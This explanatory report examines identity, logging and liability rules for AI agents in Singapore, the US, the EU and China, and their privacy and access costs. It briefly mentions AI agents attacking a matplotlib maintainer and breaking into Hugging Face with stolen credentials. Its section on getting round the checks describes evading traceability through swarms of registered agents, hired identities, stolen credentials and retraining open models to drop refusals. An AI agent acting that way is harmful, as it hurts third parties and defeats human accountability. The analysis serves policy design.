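Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is the guidance that fits agents best. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, make specific people accountable for it, monitor it and inform its users. It also recommends that an agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that records show when it is acting for a user. A separate document from Singapore's cyber security agency covers agents that impersonate others.

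An employer that followed the framework could say which agent had handled the rejected application and which manager was in charge of it. But the framework is voluntary. Firms remain liable under ordinary law for what their agents do, which gives careful firms a reason to follow the framework. According to Otsuka and colleagues, Japan has also avoided binding duties, with a 2025 law that puts innovation first.

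The United States had no federal law on AI identity when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026, and the work at NIST is voluntary. Some older rules also apply to agents. Health-care organisations must give each user of electronic patient records a unique identifier and be able to examine activity in those systems, whether a nurse or a program opened the file. Under the robocall rules, an agent that phones people with an artificial voice usually needs their consent, and its phone company must sign the call. In that one setting, an American agent already carries a legally required trace, though the trace identifies the phone company rather than the agent.

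### Who pays when agents pass work on?

According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction has a liability framework made for autonomous agents. Contract, negligence and product liability law still apply when an agent harms someone, but they were written for shorter chains.

American contract law has recognised "electronic agents" for 25 years. A person can be bound by a contract that their software made, even if no human looked at it. Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can sometimes cancel if the software gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they act promptly. This rule suits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, but it fits less well when one program misinforms another, as happened to the user with the business-class ticket, who typed nothing wrong.

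Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the user sued all three firms there, none could use that defense. Each could still argue that it wasn't negligent or that another firm caused the loss, so the court would need the linked records to divide the damages between them.

The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but it has updated its product liability law, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove negligence, and if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This is very close to a rule for a chain of agents, since the victim can collect before the companies settle how much each of them owes.

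The new law also gives companies a reason to produce their records, because if a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. A company that never made a log has nothing to disclose, so this presumption works best alongside a separate duty to keep one.

This law doesn't cover the ticket either, because it applies to death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not to a purely financial loss such as overpaying by €940 for a flight. The user would have to rely on the contract with the agency and on whatever records the agency chose to keep.

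### The burden on small firms

The main objection to such duties is that much of their cost is fixed. Suppose a travel agency has to spend €20,000 a year to set up logs, protect them and answer requests for them. An agency that makes 2 million bookings a year would pay one cent per booking, while one that makes 2,000 would pay €10, which might be its whole profit on a cheap ticket.

The EU Act can also give small deployers duties they don't expect. A recruiter with five employees might tell a general-purpose agent to rank job applications, a use that its maker never intended. Because this changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one, the recruiter can become its provider under the Act, with a duty to design the logging and prepare the technical documents. Small firms are less likely than large ones to have lawyers who would notice this. Firms that operate in several countries also face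 rules that don't match. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still break China's labelling rules.

Experience with phone calls supports the complaint. The FCC gave small companies extra time to start signing, and the Congressional Research Service names high costs for smaller providers as one reason so many calls still lack a full signature. Requirements also tend to grow. The FCC now wants every phone company to collect many details from each company that sends it calls, including copies of the owners' identity documents and information about any investigations in the past five years.

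But letting small firms off can help scammers. TNS says the slow change to newer networks allows scammers to hide their campaigns among smaller carriers, and the FCC has proposed ending its remaining extensions. An exemption for small deployers of AI agents would encourage fraudsters to set up as one. If merchants then began to distrust all small deployers, the honest ones would suffer.

Supporters of a legal duty reply that a common minimum can be cheaper for everyone than having none. If the law fixes what an agent's log must contain, the software maker can build it in once for all its customers, and the five-person recruiter only has to leave it switched on. Grocery manufacturers had a similar reason to accept one barcode for every chain. A legal duty also stops careful firms from losing business to rivals that save money by keeping no records.

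This reply is persuasive for products bought ready-made, but much less so for a firm that assembles an agent from several suppliers' parts. It also depends on choosing the right minimum. Six months of detailed logs in three incompatible formats would be expensive for each ticket firm and might not help the user at all. Requiring each firm to keep only the task number, the limits it received and passed on, and a contact for the firm on either side would cost little more than keeping an ordinary order record. Those records would have been enough to trace the €300 limit to the agency.

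## What do agent identifiers cost in privacy and access, and who escapes them?

The records that would help the user get a refund for the wrong ticket could also let strangers learn a lot about the user. How much they could learn depends largely on whether the agent has the same identifier across different services.

### Joining up one person's errands

Suppose the user's assistant goes by "assistant-77" everywhere. In one week it books a flight, orders something from a medical shop and writes to a recruiter. Each company keeps its own record:

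| Company | What it records about assistant-77 |
|---|---|
| Airline | Paris to Lisbon on 14 May, at most €300, the passenger's name |
| Medical shop | Blood-pressure monitor, to a collection point before 14 May |
| Recruiter | Wants work in Lisbon, free on 15 May, current employer must not know |

A data broker that buys all three records can use the identifier to link them. The airline's record contains a name, so the broker can attach that name to the other two.

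Flanagan compares this to tracking across websites, which engineers have spent years trying to limit. A broker has to guess a person's purposes from the pages they visit, but an agent may state them in its request, along with its limits and the decisions the person has handed over to it. Besides the hidden job interview, Flanagan's examples include someone whose disability makes websites hard to use and someone working out whether they can afford to retire.

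Flanagan bases this warning on the history of the web and gives no figures for how often the problem occurs with agents. Changing the identifier would remove only one of the links. If the assistant pays all three companies with the same card or gives them the same email address, the broker can match those instead.

### A different identifier for each service

The workshop proposal described by Hadfield and colleagues uses "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". The assistant would be q7f2 to the airline, m9k4 to the medical shop and t3x8 to the recruiter. A registry could make these by hashing the user's account number with the company's name and a secret known only to the registry. The airline would see q7f2 every time and could recognise a returning customer, but it couldn't work out that q7f2 and m9k4 belong to the same person.

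For the flight, and assuming that the assistant deals with the airline directly, the proposal could work like this:

1. The user proves their identity to an independent registry and registers the assistant. The registry stores the user's name and an "agent profile", which covers the model behind the assistant, its supplier, what it may do and who approved that.
2. The assistant asks for fares. The airline shows them to anyone, so it checks nothing.
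3. The assistant asks the airline to hold a seat. The airline confirms with the registry that q7f2 exists.
4. The assistant wants to pay. The airline asks for one item from the profile, the permission to spend up to €300.
5. The payment later fails and the airline loses money. It takes its records of q7f2 to a court, which can order the registry to name the person responsible.

The checks are optional, and each company decides how many it needs. Hadfield and colleagues would expect more checks on an agent trying to rent AI chips or synthesise biological material.

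| | Learns | Doesn't learn from the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | That q7f2 has a registered principal and may spend €300; everything q7f2 has done on its own site | The user's name, or what the assistant does elsewhere |
| Registry | The user's name, all three identifiers, and when the airline asked about q7f2 | Which flight the assistant bought |
| Court | The name behind q7f2, and the airline's records | What m9k4 and t3x8 did, unless its order covers them |

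An airline needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket, so the pseudonym mostly hides the user's identity from the five other airlines where the assistant only compared prices.

The registry is the weak point, because every check reveals to it where the assistant has been. It could instead give the assistant a signed certificate that companies could verify without contacting the registry, but even a certificate can expose the user. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, point out that the formats planned for the European Union's digital identity wallets include the same issuer signature every time a credential is presented. An issuer that sees one of these presentations, for instance because a shop passes it on, can recognise its signature and identify the user. Cryptographers have known how to avoid this since at least 2001, but the schemes are harder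 to deploy.

The profile may also include the agent's "intent", a general description of its goal. Flanagan worries about this kind of information, and the proposal would store it beside the user's name. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party hold the sensitive parts and release them only through legal process after the agent has caused harm.

They are less clear about who can ask for the name. In one passage, companies can trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", and in another, disclosure requires due process. The pseudonym protects very little if a complaint from the airline is enough to get the name, but if it takes a court order, people with small losses will rarely get one. The buyer of the wrong ticket lost €940 and might spend more than that to find out which company ran the agency's agent.

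One option is to treat businesses and individuals differently. A company that sells tickets to the public has little reason to hide its name, so its agents could show it, but pseudonyms matter for the person buying a ticket.

### China's split registry

He and colleagues describe a national system for China that divides the registry between two government bodies, so that neither alone can identify an agent's owner. They call this "split-knowledge binding".

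To join, a person passes a face check by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives the State Information Center (SIC), a body under the national planning agency, only confirmation that the person is real and a reference number for them. SIC links that number to each of the person's agents. When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a new signed proof that it belongs to some verified person, and the service keeps the proof.

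| Holder | What it can connect |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number to the person's legal identity |
| SIC | The reference number to the person's agents |
| China Internet Network Information Center | An agent's public address to its current location and key |
| Airline or other service | An agent's public address to its requests |

If the airline complains about an agent, an authority with legal power first orders SIC to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to say whose number it is. Only that authority sees both answers. Companies register through the state's business register instead.

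The split protects against a thief or a dishonest employee better than a single registry would, because SIC holds the agent records and the ministry holds the names, so one stolen database wouldn't link the two. But the barrier is organisational, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no encryption stops the state from ordering both bodies to cooperate. The system also doesn't tell people that an authority has identified them.

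Each of the two bodies can log its own step, and He and colleagues argue that this leaves a visible trail. But nobody can follow that trail from end to end, because an overseer who joined the two logs would hold both halves. The researchers suggest an oversight body, which doesn't exist yet, with the power to demand and compare the logs.

The choice of ministry is another weakness. The Ministry of Public Security also runs China's police, and He and colleagues list law-enforcement authorities among those who may trace an agent. In a police investigation, the people asking for a name and the people holding it could therefore work for the same ministry, and only SIC's half would have to come from outside it.

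The Chinese system also does less than the workshop proposal to prevent a person's activities from being linked. The person's reference number differs from one service to another, but services never see it. They see the agent's public address, which is the same everywhere, so the airline, the medical shop and the recruiter could still join their records. SIC can link all of one person's agents and cut them all off at once if a government agency formally asks. According to He and colleagues, it is unsettled which agencies may ask and whether the person can appeal.

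The lead author, He, runs a company with a stake in the system's operator, and the co-authors work for institutions involved in it, so their admissions are more credible than their reassurances. They wrote before the public launch, which was planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of whether the launch happened or how it went.

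### What the official documents support

The rules for the identity service are in *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), a regulation from China's Ministry of Public Security and five other bodies, in force since 15 July 2025. It supports several of the paper's claims. Joining is voluntary, and platforms must give equal service to people who verify themselves another way. When a platform has to verify a user but needn't keep their identity details, the service should return only the result of the check.

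On other points the regulation protects privacy less than the paper suggests. It lets an internet platform obtain a user's plain identity, with the user's consent, if the law requires the platform to hold it. He and colleagues say that only specially authorised government agencies can get it. The regulation also bars the service from passing on personal data without consent "except where laws and administrative regulations provide otherwise", and doesn't mention a court order. How hard it is to trace someone therefore depends on those other laws.

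The regulation mentions neither agents nor SIC, and it doesn't say that each platform receives a different reference number. It describes a "network number" that corresponds to a person's identity. Zheng Fang of Tsinghua University says in Huanqiu's *什么是国家网络身份认证?* that this number is unique and stays the same for life. Both accounts can be true if the identity service derives a separate reference for each platform from the lifelong number, but the only evidence that it does is the paper by He and colleagues.

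Before the identity service became law, the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the draft would restrict expression and access to information, and make human rights defenders' work harder. If an agent searches and writes for its user, the same concern would apply to whatever the user asks it to do.

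China is also promoting a separate scheme without a split. In June 2026 its standards agency announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven guidance documents on how agents connect. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that officials gave weak traceability and identity management as one reason for it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration provider verifies each agent, opens an account for it and gives it a unique code. Agents must authenticate each other before any interaction, which rules out the workshop's lightest tier, where nobody checks. The ministry's explanation doesn't mention keeping the owner's identity from the provider.

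The first batch of codes went to more than 2,000 agents, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The documents are guidance, but they may become mandatory in some fields. A Chinese government policy on agents from May 2026, translated by the newsletter Sinocism, supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security.

### Who controls the registry?

A single company could also become the registry. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* describes a platform that has data on the verified user, the agent, everyone the agent deals with and everything it does. Such a platform could easily trace any action, but it would also own a detailed history of what people use agents for. Its customers would find it hard to leave, and governments would know where to ask for the data. Attaching the user's name to every message would avoid the central database, but every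 company that handled a message could then track the user.

Whoever controls agents' identities can also control their access. Amazon already refuses rivals' agents in its own store. If a company like Amazon ran the registry that thousands of shops relied on, it could shut a rival out of all of them. Fixed costs, such as a compulsory security audit, could also shut out a student's project without anyone intending it. The face check in the Chinese system is another barrier. Face recognition fails more often for some groups, as He and colleagues note, and people who fail the check can't link an agent at all.

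SpruceID proposes that agents carry their own credentials from several issuers. A bank might vouch for the payment and an employer for the permission, and the agent would show each company only what that company needs. Regulated "identity trusts", such as banks or independent organisations, would hold the link to the person and reveal it only under legal process. SpruceID says more than 840 million people are now eligible for the necessary digital credentials, up from about 65 million in 2021. The figure suggests that agents could build on documents people already have, though eligible people may not have the credentials themselves, and SpruceID sells such systems to governments.

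Having several issuers helps a developer only if shops accept all of them. If most shops recognise just the two largest, those two decide which developers' agents get access. A rule requiring shops to accept any issuer that meets a published standard would prevent this, but it would also give careless issuers a market. Some phone companies were careless in this way when they gave top grades to robocalls.

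Blockchain registries have no gatekeeper, so anyone can add an agent. But they also contain fake entries, and their history is public, which lets anyone link an agent's records. Xia and colleagues describe a newer Ethereum standard, ERC-8126, that combines self-registration with privacy-protecting cryptographic proofs. It also gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, though someone would still have to decide which score is too high.

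### Getting round the checks

Nobody has to register to run an agent. The software behind the attack on the matplotlib maintainer was free to download, and an operator who also runs an open model at home doesn't need an account with a model provider.

Other operators will register too many agents. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that an attacker can obtain valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, and so can run a swarm of agents that each look legitimate. The Chinese system verifies a person once, then lets them link any number of agents.

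Limits per person are better than limits per agent, but people can get round those too. Suppose a reseller wants to hold forty seats on a popular flight and expects to make €20 on each, or €800 in total:

- If the airline allows two seats per agent, the reseller registers twenty agents for next to nothing.
- If it allows two seats per person, the reseller needs twenty people who will register in their own names. At €30 each they cost €600, so the scheme still pays.
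- If it allows one seat per person, the reseller needs forty people, who cost €1,200, and loses money.

The last limit works only while the reseller stays with one airline. The same forty people can register at a second airline, which raises the reseller's income to €1,600 while the cost stays at €1,200. Pairwise identifiers make this easier, because the two airlines can't compare their lists. The registry could notice the pattern, but only by watching its users more closely.

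A per-person limit also requires the airline to know which agents act for the same person. Hadfield and colleagues don't say whether two agents of one person would show an airline the same identifier. The Chinese system deliberately hides the connection, and He and colleagues concede that a platform that bans someone's agent can't stop that person from linking a new one.

People can also evade tracing by paying to use someone else's name. He and colleagues write that every system of real-name registration has produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. A court that followed the trace would find a real person who had sold their name for €30 and couldn't pay for the damage.

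If an agent uses a stolen credential, the trace leads to the victim of the theft. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used real users' credentials, so checking those credentials would have pointed to the wrong people. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with a registered profile, so that a different model using the same credential would stand out. This might catch a thief who swaps the model, but perhaps not one who copies the whole agent. It also requires someone to keep a history of each agent's behaviour, which brings back part of the privacy problem.

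### Are banks and cloud providers enough?

Supporters of registration can reply that unregistered agents don't matter much if they can't get money, computers or access to important services. Whether refusal would work varies a lot with the harm:

| Harm | Who could refuse the agent | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchase | Bank or card network | Usually, unless the account is stolen or borrowed |
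| Hoarding of seats | Airline | Partly, because the reseller can hire names |
| The attack on the matplotlib maintainer | GitHub or the blog's host | Only if they verified the owner of every account |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Cloud provider | No, since any provider would have accepted OpenAI as a customer |

The case for agent identifiers is strongest at banks because they already have to check who their customers are. But those checks also reduce the need for a new identifier, which would mainly help the bank distinguish payments made by the agent from those made by the customer.

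Hadfield and colleagues warn that if the checks are too strict, agents may move to cryptocurrency, where payments are irreversible and need no identity check. They consider extending identity checks across the whole economy "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly". They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person approves. This could restrain an ordinary company's agent that goes wrong, but someone with an open model can retrain it to drop the refusal. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money are a better place to check identity, and many already do, but an agent that pays for its computing directly in cryptocurrency never needs an exchange.

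Cloud providers can help trace large operations. Someone who runs ten thousand agents on a powerful model has to rent a lot of chips, and a provider that knows its customers can identify them. But a single agent on a small model can run on a laptop, without a cloud provider. Customers can also avoid identity checks by choosing a provider in a country that doesn't require them, much as robocallers look for the least careful phone company.

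Agents that break into systems, like those at Hugging Face, do not request permission. He and colleagues acknowledge that their system can attribute only actions that an agent signs or that pass through a participating service.

Registration becomes less voluntary as more services refuse unregistered agents. The Chinese system does not require people to link their agents, but He and colleagues expect the pressure to do so to grow as more services demand it. If only banks and chip providers refused unregistered agents, people could still search, read and compare prices without registering. If airlines, shops and news sites also refused them, a person who relies on an agent because of a disability would have to register to use much of the web, while the reseller with forty hired names would keep operating.
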